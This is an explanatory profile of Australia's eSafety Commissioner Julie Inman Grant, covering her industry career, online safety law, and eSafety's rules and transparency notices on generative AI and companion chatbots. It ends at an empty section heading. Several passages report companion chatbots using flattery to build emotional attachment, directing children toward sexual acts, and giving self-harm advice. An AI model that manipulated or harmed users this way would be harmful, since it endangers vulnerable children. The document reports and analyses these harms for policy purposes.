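# Julie Inman Grant, Australia's eSafety Commissioner: career, tenure and views on AI

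## From technology lobbyist to online safety regulator, 1990s to January 2022

Julie Inman Grant is an American-born Australian public servant who has been Australia's eSafety Commissioner since January 2017. She heads eSafety, the country's independent online safety regulator. Parliament set it up in 2015 to protect children and later extended its remit to adults. The office takes public complaints about abuse and illegal material, can order platforms to remove it, and enforces rules on technology companies. Since 2023 she has also applied those powers to generative AI. Her current term runs from 16 January 2022 to 15 January 2027, according to *eSafety Commissioner*, an entry in the Australian Government's official directory. McConvey (2026), in *Australia could make eSafety a committee to handle enforcement*, already calls her the outgoing commissioner.

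### Washington and Microsoft

Inman Grant comes from Seattle and studied international relations. In 1991 and 1992 she worked in the US Congress for her hometown congressman, the Republican John Miller. She handled social issues at first. She told Samarthya-Howard (2024), in *We have to do a better job of putting the burden back*, that Miller then asked her to take on technology too because Microsoft was in his district. She also spent some time in the non-profit sector. In 1995 Microsoft recruited her as one of its first lobbyists in Washington.

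Her job covered most of the ways Congress or the White House could affect a software company. She worked on encryption, including the Clipper chip (proposed encryption hardware to which the government would hold a key), and on trade with China, patents, tax and visas for skilled engineers. She was at Microsoft when the Department of Justice brought its antitrust case against the company at the end of the decade. She also helped organise the first online safety summit for children, in 1996 or 1997 depending on the account.

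Inman Grant gives her fullest account of those years in *How a single letter changed the world* (2024), a lecture she delivered at Government House in Sydney. She discusses *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace*, which the poet and Grateful Dead lyricist John Perry Barlow wrote in Davos during the 1996 World Economic Forum. Barlow told governments that they had no place in cyberspace and promised that where there were real wrongs, "we will identify them and address them by our means". In Inman Grant's view, the technology companies, including her own employer, were likewise offering to deal with any trouble themselves if Washington stayed out.

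Congress largely agreed, and Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 shields online services from liability for what their users post. Someone defamed in a post can sue the person who wrote it but generally not the site that carries it. Inman Grant told Samarthya-Howard that she helped shape the Act, including Section 230. She and her colleagues believed that too much regulation and tax would halt the internet's growth, and none of them expected the section to last nearly three decades with so little change. By the time of the lecture, she thought Barlow and the politicians had been "a little naïve" to trust such a new industry to regulate itself, and she saw the race to release AI products as a repeat of that mistake.

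She gave that verdict long after the events. In a Microsoft blog post for Safer Internet Day, evidently in 2011, Inman-Grant (she used a hyphen then) put her name to a version of the argument she now criticises, fifteen years after Barlow's email. She asked governments to strengthen the law on child abuse images, but also to work with industry on "self-regulatory frameworks" that would let innovation flourish. She was writing for her employer, and the post may reflect Microsoft's position more than her own.

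According to LittleSis' *Julie Inman*, an entry in a user-edited database, Inman Grant moved to Australia in 2000 and built up Microsoft's government, industry and community relations there and in New Zealand. She directed the company's work on internet safety, privacy and security across the Asia-Pacific from 2005 to 2009, then returned to the United States for a global role until 2012. eSafety's *Our Commissioner*, her official biography, gives her final title at Microsoft as Global Director for Safety and Privacy Policy and Outreach. By her own account, she wrote Microsoft's first trust and safety strategy in that post and tried to get its scattered teams to follow it.

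She told Samarthya-Howard that in 2010, while in that post, she "tried to bring Safety By Design to Microsoft". Safety by Design is the principle that a company should assess and reduce a product's risks before release and throughout its life. She says Microsoft turned the idea down because it was becoming a supplier to other businesses and doubted that harm to individuals belonged in its strategy, even though abusers were known to use Xbox and Skype. She names this as one of her reasons for leaving after 17 years.

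Microsoft's statements from the period support part of this account. In November 2010 Peter Cullen, the company's chief privacy strategist, described how Microsoft was extending its system of internal privacy checks to online safety (*Peter Cullen keynote address at today's FOSI conference*). More than 35 full-time and 400 part-time staff worked on privacy and online safety, and products could not ship until they had been assessed. Microsoft's *Policy Maker Guide*, from early 2011, also sets out company-wide safety standards for product development.

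People at Microsoft were already discussing a safety check before release when she says she argued for one, and in the same division, Trustworthy Computing. Her own role is harder to establish. Cullen did not mention her or use the phrase "safety by design", though the guide's "privacy by design" may be the source of the wording. He also described a process that was already running, which is hard to square with her account of a proposal that the company rejected. Both accounts could be true if Microsoft had a check in place and its managers declined to develop the idea further, but the evidence that she brought the idea there is her own word.

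### Twitter and Adobe

After Microsoft she ran a consultancy in Sydney. In 2014 she joined Twitter. Computerworld Australia gives her title there as director of public policy for Australia and South-East Asia. Her work combined lobbying, user safety and the company's philanthropy. She told Samarthya-Howard that she arrived believing social media helped people to speak truth to power, and then saw from the inside how much abuse there was and how heavily it fell on women and minorities. She recalls that when one person reported that nude pictures of them were all over the site, Twitter asked them to upload identity papers.

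While she worked at Twitter, the company cut the time needed to fill in an abuse report from 90 seconds to 30, let third parties report on a victim's behalf and introduced a mute button. She also created Position of Strength, a safety programme for women that began in Australia. Twitter later adopted it worldwide, according to Fifield and Cash (2016), the ministers who announced her appointment as commissioner. But when Jack Dorsey, a co-founder, took charge of the company again, she found that it drifted back to a hands-off approach, giving users tools to protect themselves. She says she told Dorsey that he was "putting the burden back on the user", and nearly everything she has since asked of the industry as a regulator would shift that burden to the companies.

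She left for Adobe in 2016 and ran its government relations in the Asia-Pacific for less than a year. She says she found no strong culture of corporate social responsibility there. All of this is her own recollection, given years later, after she had begun to regulate some of the same companies, and it includes no response from Dorsey or Adobe.

### The office she took over

The government announced her appointment on 23 November 2016, and she started in January 2017. The Family Online Safety Institute (FOSI) gives both dates in its biography of her; other accounts give only one. Industry experience was a condition of the job. She attributes this to Malcolm Turnbull, who thought a commissioner had to know in advance what companies would argue. Turnbull had been communications minister when the government set up the office and was prime minister by the time of her appointment.

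Inman Grant had already dealt with the office from the industry side before she led it. Fifield and Cash credit her with an important role in developing the Enhancing Online Safety for Children Act of 2015, which created the office, and with active membership of the industry and community working group that the commissioner chaired. She worked for Twitter for at least part of that time. A critic could call her move from the companies to their regulator a revolving door, though moves in the opposite direction are more common.

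By Inman Grant's count, the office had 35 staff and a budget of about AU$10 million. The first commissioner, Alastair MacGibbon, had left to advise the prime minister on cyber security, and Andree Wright was acting in his place. The government dropped the word "Children's" from the office's name when it appointed Inman Grant, but Fifield and Cash stated that the commissioner's legal powers over cyberbullying would remain solely for children. Adults would get advice and a place to report.

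The new task was image-based abuse, which means sharing an intimate image, or threatening to share it, without the person's consent. At the press conference (Fifield, Cash and Inman Grant, 2016), she said that over 3,000 websites carried such images and that 90 per cent of the images were of women. A reporter asked what she could do about a man running a site from his bedroom in Eastern Europe. She conceded that there was a "whack-a-mole phenomenon" and said there was no button to push. She offered cooperation with foreign police and regulators, and her acquaintance with the people who handle safety at the platforms. That answer still described the job in 2024, when she said that almost none of the material her investigators dealt with was hosted on Australian servers.

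The promised portal for reporting image-based abuse opened in October 2017. Inman Grant had insisted on that term instead of "revenge porn" because she thought the older name blamed the victim ("Revenge for what?"). She dates the full scheme to 2018.

### Safety by Design becomes a government programme

Safety by Design returned as an eSafety initiative in 2018, and its self-assessment tools came out in the third week of June 2021. Inman Grant gives the 2018 date in her lecture, but her official biography has her launching the initiative in 2021, which is right only for the tools. In a 2018 post, *Leading the way with safety by design*, eSafety said it had set out its intention "in June" and that draft principles were already with industry. The finished principles followed an eight-month consultation, according to Computerworld Australia's *eSafety launches 'Safety by Design' principles*,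 so they cannot have appeared much before early 2019. When the tools were released, Collier (2021), in *Key piece of the puzzle*, described them as growing out of a process eSafety had started in 2018.

The principles cover the responsibilities of the service provider, the power and autonomy of users, and transparency. Under them, a company should name people responsible for user safety, build processes to detect and remove illegal material, give users control over their privacy, and publish a yearly account of reported abuse and how well its moderation worked. Inman Grant likes to compare the idea to car safety. Manufacturers resisted seat belts as too costly until legislatures required them, and today they compete on safety ratings. In her lecture, she applies the same thinking to software, arguing that a platform with 50 parental controls for parents to switch on has not followed Safety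 by Design, because parents still have to do the work of making it safe.

None of this was compulsory. eSafety developed the programme with companies, and the principles cited examples of good practice from Facebook, Twitter and YouTube, among others. eSafety's *New tools for tech companies to prioritise safety* estimated that the full self-assessment would take about seven hours and assured companies that none of their data would reach the commissioner. That probably encouraged them to take part, but it also means that eSafety cannot tell from the tools whether anyone changed a product. eSafety later reported to the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, that organisations in more than 32 countries had accessed the tools over 500 times since July 2021, but this measures only interest. Inman Grant herself argues that history makes it unlikely companies will put safety first voluntarily,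 and says this is why the new Australian law included powers to compel them.

### Reappointment and the Online Safety Act

Pressure for a stronger law grew during the pandemic. In 2020 eSafety received 21,000 public reports of illegal content, 90 per cent more than in 2019, according to The Strategist's *Australia’s eSafety Commissioner targets abuse online as Covid-19 supercharges cyberbullying*. Reports of image-based abuse rose by 114 per cent. Nearly 40 per cent more adults reported harassment, but eSafety still had no power to order the removal of the material they reported.

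Parliament passed the Online Safety Act in 2021, and it came into force on 23 January 2022. That day, the communications minister announced that the government had reappointed Inman Grant for five years from 16 January. In *eSafety Commissioner Reappointed*, the minister, Fletcher (2022), cited her experience of working for big technology companies as one of her qualifications.

Most people encounter the Act through a removal notice, which orders a platform or website to take down particular material. A notice can cover the cyberbullying of a child, serious abuse of an adult, an intimate image shared without consent, or illegal content such as child sexual abuse material. ZDNet's *Inman Grant's reappointment as eSafety commissioner comes with new powers* reported that the Act cut the compliance time from 48 hours to 24 and included adults for the first time. The threshold is much higher for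 adults than for children. Inman Grant says eSafety must be able to show a serious intent to harm, in material that is menacing, harassing and offensive.

Anyone who ignores such a notice risks a fine of up to 500 penalty units, the unit Australian law uses to set fines. In January 2022 a unit was worth AU$222, so the maximum was AU$111,000 for an individual and five times that, AU$555,000, for a company. A fine that size could ruin a small business but is very little for the largest platforms. Inman Grant has said more than once that damage to reputation and revenue influences companies more than regulation does.

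Her other two powers concern how a service runs as a whole. With a transparency notice, she can compel a company to report how it meets the Basic Online Safety Expectations, a list of what the government expects of online services. She might ask what a service does to find child sexual abuse material, and she can publish what she learns. She says governments had asked the industry such questions for decades with little success, and she considers getting answers a gain in itself.

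Codes and standards are enforceable rules for whole parts of the industry. Companies draft a code, and the commissioner registers it if it protects the public well enough. Otherwise, she can write a standard instead. The first round, on child sexual exploitation and pro-terror material, divided the industry into eight sectors. By July 2024, six sectors had codes drafted by the industry. Inman Grant had rejected the drafts for the other two, which included messaging, gaming, dating and file storage, and had written standards for them herself.

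If, for example, classmates of a 14-year-old girl set up an account to humiliate her, she or a parent first reports the posts to the platform. If the platform leaves them up, the family can go to eSafety with a record of the posts and of the failed report. An investigator (eSafety had about 50 in 2024) decides whether the material amounts to cyberbullying of a child and, if so, usually starts by informally asking the platform to remove it. Most cases end at this stage. Inman Grant puts the success rate at about 90 per cent and attributes it mostly to cooperation. If the platform refuses, eSafety can issue a removal notice, and the company can be fined if it doesn't comply within 24 hours.

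If the target had been the girl's teacher, the early steps would be much the same, and the investigator could still ask the platform to apply its own terms of service. But a formal notice would require proof of serious intent to harm, and the platform could decide whether to remove cruel posts that fell short of that.

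## First positions on generative AI, 2023 to 2024

A removal notice only helps once somebody has posted something harmful. When ChatGPT and the new image generators reached the public, Inman Grant began to argue that regulators had to act before a company released its product.

### The draft article of April 2023

She set out that case in an opinion article titled "To Regulate or Not to Regulate AI: That is not the question". The text is in documents that eSafety released under freedom of information law. In emails dated 6 April 2023, a staff member sent her an 850-word rewrite, short enough for the *Australian Financial Review*, and she replied that she had tinkered with it and was comfortable with the content. No published copy has been found, so the article may never have been published.

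Inman Grant begins with films in which machines turn on their makers. She writes that the newly released systems "are not sentient – so far – but the threat they pose is genuine". As evidence, she lists harms already reported: chatbots behaving like sociopaths, false and defamatory claims, realistic deepfakes and images of child sexual abuse. She says these harms arose because companies did not build in detection tools and other guardrails from the start.

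The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, had just published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Thousands of people in the industry signed it. Inman Grant doubted the letter would slow development, because the technology could be worth trillions and any established company that failed to invest risked losing its place. She wanted politicians, ethicists, community groups, regulators and academics to press for Safety by Design instead.

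Her title reflects her view that governments would regulate AI and had only to decide how. Italy had in effect banned ChatGPT by stopping it from processing Italians' data. She does not believe a ban would work, though her only stated reason is that Australia also wants the benefits of AI. She also rejects acting only after the damage is done, which leaves what companies do before release. Safety by Design had been largely voluntary for five years, and she wonders whether "we need to take a different tack". She suggests shifting the burden of proof, so that before releasing a product a company would have to show that it had assessed the risks, understood the possible harms and engineered out misuse.

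This is the boldest idea in the draft and the least developed. She does not say who would examine the company's evidence, how much would be enough, or whether a regulator could stop a release. If a regulator could, each product would in effect be banned until its maker satisfied the regulator, which is closer to Italy's approach than she seems to allow. She does recognise that auditing a company's code or testing its systems from outside would require far more technical skill than regulators had.

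Inman Grant is fairly gentle with the industry. She calls OpenAI's safety charter "laudable", but says she has seen no evidence that the company applies it effectively. One colleague wanted to delete a line about Silicon Valley's motto, "move fast and break things", because it made all technology companies look irresponsible. The released text omits the line, though Inman Grant was using the phrase in public by August.

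Much of the argument reached the public in other forms. On 11 May, AAP's *'Genie out of the bottle' on artificial intelligence* (2023) reported her view that technology had moved faster than policy but that regulators should still hold AI platforms to account. In October she wrote in The Policymaker's *Safeguarding the future* (2023) that anyone who provides access to AI is responsible for making sure it does no harm, and compared this to the rules on seat belts and the testing of medicines. She did not repeat the proposal about the burden of proof.

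### Existential risk and immediate harms

The draft gives half a sentence to the possibility that AI could destroy humanity ("Existential threats to humanity aside") and moves on to everyday dangers. Inman Grant mentions chatbots that could steer people towards an agenda their makers had preloaded. More persuasive forms of child grooming, sexual extortion and impersonation are among the things that scare her most. She returns to existential risk only at the end, where she allows that current models may not be "hellbent on taking over the world" but still calls them a critical threat to societies and democracies.

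Inman Grant gave existential risk from AI slightly more weight in her July 2024 lecture at Government House. She said that in 2023 governments had finally taken notice of the "long-term existential threat to humanity" that would come with artificial general intelligence, meaning AI able to match people across most intellectual tasks. She said they had also noticed the immediate harms already appearing online. Her wording suggests that she accepts the long-term threat as real, although she was describing what governments had noticed. She gave no probability or date, did not explain how the threat might come about, and proposed no policy for it, so her view of its likelihood is unclear. Elsewhere in the lecture she said AI could do irreversible damage to society without guardrails, but she did not say this meant extinction.

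Most of what she said about AI that evening concerned deepfakes. She said anyone with a smartphone could now make one for almost nothing, while the harm to the victim was "devastating, lingering and incalculable". She called for faster detection, because a fake could spread widely before anyone established the truth, and for rules on content provenance, the record of where an image or video came from. She saw dangers for elections as well as for individuals. When the host asked whether her greatest nightmare was technology outpacing policy, she said it was instead that someone might take their own life after coming to eSafety for help that the office could not give.

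That answer fits her job, because her office deals daily with complaints from individuals. But she still had little evidence that AI was driving those complaints. In the year to May 2024, complaints about image-based abuse were 242 per cent higher than four years earlier, mainly because overseas criminals were extorting young men over sexual images. She did not link that rise to AI. She also said deepfake abuse had "surged", but gave no figure. In October 2024 eSafety still described grooming by chatbot as only a matter of time, eighteen months after her draft had warned that it could come soon. By then criminals were already using face-swapping software on video calls to trap victims.

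### The August 2023 position statement

In August 2023 eSafety received its first reports of students using generative AI to make sexually explicit content to bully other students. Inman Grant disclosed them in eSafety's *New recommendations to curb harms of generative AI* when the office released its position statement on the technology. The office had already received reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse material and a "small but growing number" about deepfake pornography. It gave no totals, so the reports don't show how common the problem was. She also warned that police may have difficulty identifying real children who need rescue if they cannot tell synthetic images from photographs.

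In the statement, eSafety asks developers to act throughout a model's life. When collecting data, they should obtain informed consent for its use. They should design the product for its users' ages, with robust age checks. Before release, they should "red-team" the model, which means deliberately attacking it to discover how people could misuse it, and "violet-team" it, which also involves working on defences against what the attackers find. Once it is in use, people need a way to report harm and get help in real time, and staff need a route to the police, support services and hotlines. eSafety also recommends routine stress tests by diverse teams, regular evaluation, external audits and a properly resourced trust and safety team.

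Developers were free to ignore this advice. It also suits a company that runs its model as an online service better than a developer who publishes one for download. That developer can test the model before release but has little chance of offering real-time support to people who run it on their own computers.

Inman Grant conceded that regulation "can only take us so far". She warned that regulating AI only after the fact could become a game of "whack-a-troll", an update of her 2016 whack-a-mole line. She also told responsible investors to demand Safety by Design from the companies they fund, according to AAP's *Commissioner warns of 'tech wreck' from unchecked abuse*, evidently from 2024.

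### Binding rules for search engines and AI models

Inman Grant's first opportunity to include generative AI in a binding code was the code for search engines. The industry had already drafted it when Microsoft and Google announced that they were adding generative AI to search. She delayed her decision and asked for a new draft, which she registered on 12 September 2023. Since 12 March 2024, the code has required search companies to take steps to keep child sexual abuse material out of AI-generated results, to reduce the risk of users creating synthetic versions of it, and to make clear when a user is interacting with AI.

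The rules for AI models themselves took longer. They are in the standards that Inman Grant wrote after she rejected two of the industry's draft codes on 31 May 2023. eSafety's *Explanatory Statement* (2024) records a public consultation from 20 November to 21 December 2023, two round tables and 51 written submissions. Inman Grant signed both standards on 19 June 2024 and eSafety registered them two days later. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Online Safety Industry Standard 2024 under the Online Safety Act 2021*, the period in which Parliament could disallow the standards ended on 18 November, and they came into force on 22 December 2024.

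Generative AI falls mainly under eSafety's 2024 standard for designated internet services. These are websites, apps and online storage that do not belong to another category in the Act, such as social media or messaging. A companion standard covers messaging, gaming and dating services. Both standards apply to companies anywhere in the world, but only for the services they provide to people in Australia.

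The standard places its heaviest AI duties on what it calls high impact generative AI services. These let people produce material with a machine learning model and are capable of producing sexually explicit content rated X18+, or content so extreme that Australia's classification scheme refuses it a rating. A service is excluded from the category if its provider has built in controls that make the risk of such output "immaterial", so a chatbot with working filters does not have these duties. This exclusion is probably the closest the standard comes to the burden of proof in her draft, because it gives companies a legal reason to install guardrails early.

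A provider in the category must:

- prevent its AI features from producing child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material
- test its models regularly and fix what it finds promptly
- detect child sexual abuse material automatically in training data, prompts and outputs
- make the model's output distinguishable as AI-generated
- show a prominent warning to users who look for images of child sexual abuse.

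If it has at least a million monthly active users in Australia, it must also run a yearly programme of investment in safety technology.

Model distribution platforms, where users upload models for others to use, have lighter duties. Their terms must require whoever uploads a model to have taken appropriate steps against its use for child exploitation or terrorist material. If they learn that a model has been used this way, they must act, for instance by limiting access to it. They must also deter and disrupt such use and accept complaints, but they don't have to test every model they host. A company that supplies a pre-trained model to other businesses is in the lowest tier and must do little more than provide documents on request and notify eSafety of certain changes. The main burden therefore falls on the business that offers a model to the public. This is odd for a regulator who wants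 safety built in at the start, though a developer with its own public chatbot can still fall into the strictest category.

The standard does not name nudify services. Digital Policy Alert lists them under the companion standard for messaging and gaming, but they fit the definition of high impact generative AI because a typical service can produce a sexual image of a child as easily as one of an adult and has no adequate controls to prevent it. eSafety took action against a nudify provider in 2025. However, the duty to prevent output covers child exploitation and pro-terror material, not fake nudes of adults. If someone makes a fake nude of a woman and shares it or threatens to, she has to rely on the separate scheme for image-based abuse.

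The standard also has limited reach over open models. Its duties apply to services, so they largely don't cover a person who downloads a model and runs it privately. According to a note to the standard, some providers cannot see into or control the models they use, and will have to rely on whatever other safeguards are available.

### Objections over privacy

The strongest opposition to the drafts was about scanning private files and messages. In her lecture, Inman Grant said that a leading company "named after a fruit" had called the proposals a "dystopian dragnet" that would lead to mass surveillance of law-abiding people. She considered this a fear campaign. Her account may not be exact, because the article about Apple that the lecture's editor cites for the phrase is dated 4 September 2023, more than two months before eSafety published the drafts. The phrase may come from Apple's broader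 argument against scanning photographs.

Inman Grant told providers of encrypted services that eSafety did not expect them to break or weaken end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and recipient read a message. But she did not accept that they could therefore do nothing. She called doing nothing "wilful blindness" and said it put adults' privacy ahead of children's right to live free from abuse.

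The final text supports her on encryption, because it does not require anyone to build a new way to decrypt messages or introduce a "systemic weakness", although a provider that relies on this exemption must take appropriate alternative action. The objection about surveillance is harder to dismiss. eSafety said that the duties to detect known material do not require companies to scan for anything that experts have not already verified as abuse or terrorist content. But a high impact AI service must also look for child sexual abuse material in prompts and outputs, and new images will not be in any database of verified ones. A supporter of the standard could reasonably answer that a prompt is an instruction to a company's machine rather than private correspondence, but people do tell chatbots private things.

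Some companies also worried that Australia would set a precedent for other countries. When the standards took effect, eSafety acknowledged that they would have consequences abroad. Comms Room's *Preventing harm* quoted eSafety as saying that there is "no Australian internet", so companies would have to make changes wherever they had their headquarters.

### The proposal for mandatory guardrails

In her 2023 draft, Inman Grant had supported a review of AI regulation led by Ed Husic, the minister for industry and science. By September 2024 that work had produced a proposal for mandatory guardrails, which would require organisations to test high-risk AI, manage its risks, keep records and tell people when they were dealing with it. The government set out three options for doing this: adapting existing laws one at a time, passing a framework law for existing regulators to apply, or passing a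 separate AI Act.

eSafety, in *Introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings*, supported the guardrails in October 2024 and preferred the framework law in principle. It argued that a law about one technology would soon fall behind, and that governments might then need another law for each new invention. A separate AI regulator could also duplicate rules that eSafety already enforced. The office pointed out that its search code and its new standard already required some of the same testing and risk management. It had also issued 27 transparency notices, some with questions about AI, and from July 2024 it required eight providers to report every six months for two years.

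eSafety had an interest in the outcome, since a framework law would leave its powers intact and a new regulator might not. Its point about duplication is still a good one. The argument against technology-specific law is weaker, because four months earlier the office had put AI-specific categories into its own standard, though a standard is easier to amend than an Act.

In its submission, eSafety also asked for a broader idea of harm. The proposal referred to risks to physical or mental health and safety, and eSafety wanted it to include psychological and emotional safety, particularly where an abuser uses AI to control a partner. Another example was nudify services, which the proposed principles seemed to treat as a danger to society in general. eSafety wanted the government to recognise the danger to the rights and safety of the person in the picture.

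The government did not go ahead with the guardrails. Its National AI Plan of December 2025 relied mainly on existing laws instead. A few months earlier, in a submission on data and digital technology, eSafety (2025) had said it supported an approach "building upon existing regulatory frameworks".

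## Action on AI companions, deepfakes and Grok, 2025 to 2026

Australia had no separate AI law, so Inman Grant had to use her existing powers to deal with each new AI product. Early in 2025 she turned her attention to AI companions, chatbots designed for ongoing conversation, friendship or romance rather than for completing tasks.

### School reports and the first advisory

In *Swimming between the digital flags*, her June 2025 speech to the National Press Club, Inman Grant said that children as young as 10 were in some cases spending up to five hours a day talking to sexualised chatbots. Her concern began when schools told her office that the companions had directed these children to engage in explicit and harmful sexual acts. By September, she had told ABC News that children aged 10 and 11 were spending as many as six hours a day with chatbots, "most of them sexualised chatbots", according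 to Cyber Daily's *‘Clear and present’ danger* (2025).

She did not say in the speech how many schools had made such reports or how many children they involved. Reports like these give a regulator good reason to investigate, but they cannot show how common the problem is.

eSafety responded with the first of a new series of online safety advisories. Digital Policy Alert's *Australia* entry dates it to 18 February 2025. In the advisory, eSafety's *AI chatbots and companions*, the office counted more than 100 companions on the market, many of them free and advertised on mainstream platforms. Users could customise some of them into characters such as "the naughty classmate". The office warned of dangerous advice about drugs, self-harm and eating disorders, of dependency and withdrawal from friends, and of emotional attachments that lead children to overspend on "exclusive" features. It also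 thought that long exposure to sexualised conversation could make a child easier for a predator to groom. It mentioned the suicide of a 14-year-old boy in the United States, which it said had been linked to heavy use of such a service. Many of the psychological effects on the list are possibilities, and eSafety words them that way: overuse "may" overstimulate the brain's reward pathways, for instance.

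The advisory placed no new duty on companies. Most of its practical advice is for families to set limits, use parental controls and encourage offline hobbies and friendships. This fits awkwardly with Inman Grant's view that parents should not carry the burden, and she seems to have known it. In eSafety's *New safety advisory warns unrestricted chatbots threaten child development*, she presented the guidance as something to use "in the meantime", until the industry adopted Safety by Design.

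In her Press Club speech, Inman Grant explained more fully why she considered companions dangerous. She said their makers design them to create emotional attachment through human-like replies and constant flattery. She also discussed the wrongful death suit against Character.AI in the United States, in which the company's lawyers had argued that free speech protected the chatbot's output. The judge rejected that argument, and Inman Grant said Australia should likewise reject companions released without proper safeguards.

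### What the codes require of chatbots

In the same speech she said she had asked the industry to strengthen protections around companions in its draft codes on age-restricted material. The industry had agreed the week before to some of the changes. She gave herself until the end of July to decide, and said she would write mandatory standards if the drafts still fell short. She registered six codes in September 2025, and they came into force on 9 March 2026.

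The codes cover pornography, violence, and material on self-harm, suicide and disordered eating. In eSafety's March 2026 release, Inman Grant explained that a companion service can comply either by preventing its chatbot from generating such content or by using appropriate age assurance (checking or estimating users' ages) to keep children away from it. A company can therefore still offer sexual conversation to adults if it keeps children out. Services must also provide crisis and mental health information.

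In March she essentially argued that whoever runs a place that is risky for children has to control who enters. Most of the companion services she had questioned only asked users to state their age when they signed up, which she said was "no longer good enough" in Australia. Bars and casinos already work on this principle. Online, though, part of the burden falls on adults, because a service that keeps its sexual content has to find out their ages too.

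A company that breaches a direction to comply with a code risks a penalty of up to AU$49.5 million, according to eSafety (2025). A later release put the maximum at AU$54.6 million. Both figures are far above the 2022 maximum for ignoring a removal notice. Companies must also tell eSafety about relevant changes to their services and report on compliance when asked, according to its notes for a meeting with Character.AI on 17 September 2025, released in the *LOG 152 Document Set* (2026).

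The codes restrict certain kinds of content, but much of her criticism concerns a user's relationship with a companion, including the flattery, the attachment and the time users spend with it. A companion that never mentions sex or self-harm could satisfy the codes and still leave a lonely 12-year-old dependent on it. Members of the lower house tried to close that gap in 2026 by amending the digital duty of care bill. According to Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions*, services would have to protect children from chatbots built to imitate emotional closeness and make users rely on them instead of on other people.

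### The notices to four companion companies

On 16 October 2025, five months before the codes took effect, eSafety sent transparency notices to Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI. Character.AI was by far the largest, with almost 160,000 monthly users in Australia, according to AAP's *Crackdown to protect kids from AI-induced self-harm*. Inman Grant said she did not want Australian children to become "casualties of powerful technologies thrust onto the market without guardrails". Larger platforms such as X and Meta, and potentially OpenAI, were expected to face similar scrutiny next, according to a report on the notices by the marketing institute AMI, *‘It’s all about emotional manipulation … for monetisation’* (2025).

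The notices covered July to September 2025. eSafety asked each company how it checked ages, enforced its terms of service and staffed its safety work. It also asked about the training data and fine-tuning behind the models, whether the company red-teamed them, and what it did with harmful prompts and outputs. eSafety published the answers in March 2026 in *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*.

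None of the four had robust age checks. They relied on app store ratings, on users declaring their own age, or on both. Beyond that, the companies differed a good deal:

| Company | Main gaps, July to September 2025 | Changes made or promised since |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | Did not ban or suspend users for prompts seeking new child sexual abuse material, or report those prompts to the US clearing house | Age checks for Australian users from early 2026; no chat in its under-18 version; analysis of the sentiment of conversations |
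| Chai | Did not check outputs on all its models; did not direct users to support when it detected self-harm in prompts | Chat only for paying subscribers; redirection of some harmful prompts; better tools for user reports |
| Chub AI | Did not check prompts and outputs on all its models; did not detect prompts about self-harm; no dedicated safety staff or moderators | Withdrew from Australia |
| Nomi | Did not check prompts and outputs on all its models; did not direct users to support over self-harm; no dedicated safety staff or moderators | Better detection of child sexual abuse and self-harm material; further age checks |

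Character.AI was the only service that directed users to help when it detected self-harm. It also suspended or banned users when new child sexual abuse material appeared in the chatbot's replies, but not when they only asked for it. Nomi suspended users for seven days if they repeatedly sought such material, which eSafety considered inadequate for unlawful conduct. Neither Nomi nor Chai said it reported the material to the authorities or to the American clearing house, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. Chub AI had gaps elsewhere, but said that when it found abuse images in prompts, it removed and reported them, warned the user that the behaviour was criminal and deleted the account.

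The companies also gave worldwide totals of the user reports they had confirmed as breaches of their rules. Character.AI had 3,164 about pornography, 1,527 about child sexual exploitation and abuse, and 642 about self-harm. Chai had 504, 8 and 28 in the same categories, and Nomi had 0, 2 and 2. These totals are a poor guide to which service was safest, because Character.AI has far more users and a company can only confirm breaches of rules it has. Chub AI's terms, for example, did not mention pornography. Its 47 reports about child abuse all concerned drawings and all came from trusted flaggers, which are organisations or people with recognised expertise in harmful content.

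eSafety welcomed the changes that followed. Chub AI's exit is the clearest result, since it removed the service from the Australian market, although anyone who can disguise their location may still reach it. Chai's subscription probably keeps out some children, but a payment page is not an age check, and a child who gets past it meets the same chatbot. The notices may not have been the only reason for Character.AI's changes either, because the company was also defending itself in the American courts.

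All of this comes from what the companies told eSafety. The regulator can use a transparency notice to compel answers, but the notice alone does not let its staff test whether a filter works.

### What children told eSafety

A year after the advisory, eSafety ran an online survey of 1,950 children aged 10 to 17 for *Talking to machines*, between 2 February and 4 March 2026. It describes the sample as demographically representative. The survey found that 78 per cent had used an AI assistant such as ChatGPT and 8 per cent had used an AI companion, but only 4 per cent had used a companion in the previous four weeks. Character.AI was the most widely used companion. Five per cent of children had ever used it, compared with 1 per cent for Chai and less than 0.5 per cent each for Chub AI and Nomi.

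eSafety estimates that 8 per cent amounts to about 200,000 children, which is hardly trivial. But half of those who had used an assistant had used it for at least one personal or social reason. That is about 39 per cent of all children, or nearly a million on eSafety's population figure, almost five times as many as had ever tried a companion.

Among children who had used either kind of tool, 33 per cent had asked for advice about what to do in a situation and the same share had asked about their physical health. Feelings or challenges were a topic for 22 per cent, 20 per cent had asked about mental health or wellbeing, and 17 per cent had used AI to "hang out together" or chat about their interests. In its findings on the notices, eSafety calls these "companion-type purposes", and 54 per cent of users had used AI for at least one of them. The label is generous, since it covers a child asking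 ChatGPT about a sprained ankle, a question an earlier generation would have typed into a search engine. Functional uses were much more common, with 91 per cent using AI for information, learning or translation.

One in five users had had an interaction that eSafety classed as potentially inappropriate or harmful, such as bad advice, bullying or controlling behaviour. About a third had shared personal or sensitive information. The headline findings combine assistants and companions in both figures, so they cannot show which is more dangerous.

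The survey neither confirms nor refutes what the schools reported. One in five users turned to AI at least daily, but the published figures do not show how many hours a day they spent on it or how many children had sexual conversations. A few 10-year-olds could be spending five hours a day with a sexualised chatbot without much affecting a national sample. The figures are still a reason not to treat those children as typical.

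Her emphasis on companions is defensible if she was targeting the most dangerous products first. The four services had worse safeguards than a parent would expect, and the possible harm to an individual child was severe. But her emphasis was misleading about where most children encounter AI, and the notices left out the assistants that far more of them use. Inman Grant had begun to take this into account by March 2026, when she said that the line between homework assistants and companions was starting to blur. Her tone was calmer in eSafety's *From homework to heartache*, the release that accompanied the survey, where she said many young people were using these tools in positive ways and told families that AI "is not a trusted adult". The codes already applied to general chatbots, and eSafety said it was requiring AI providers to demonstrate that they complied.

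### Nudify services and Grok

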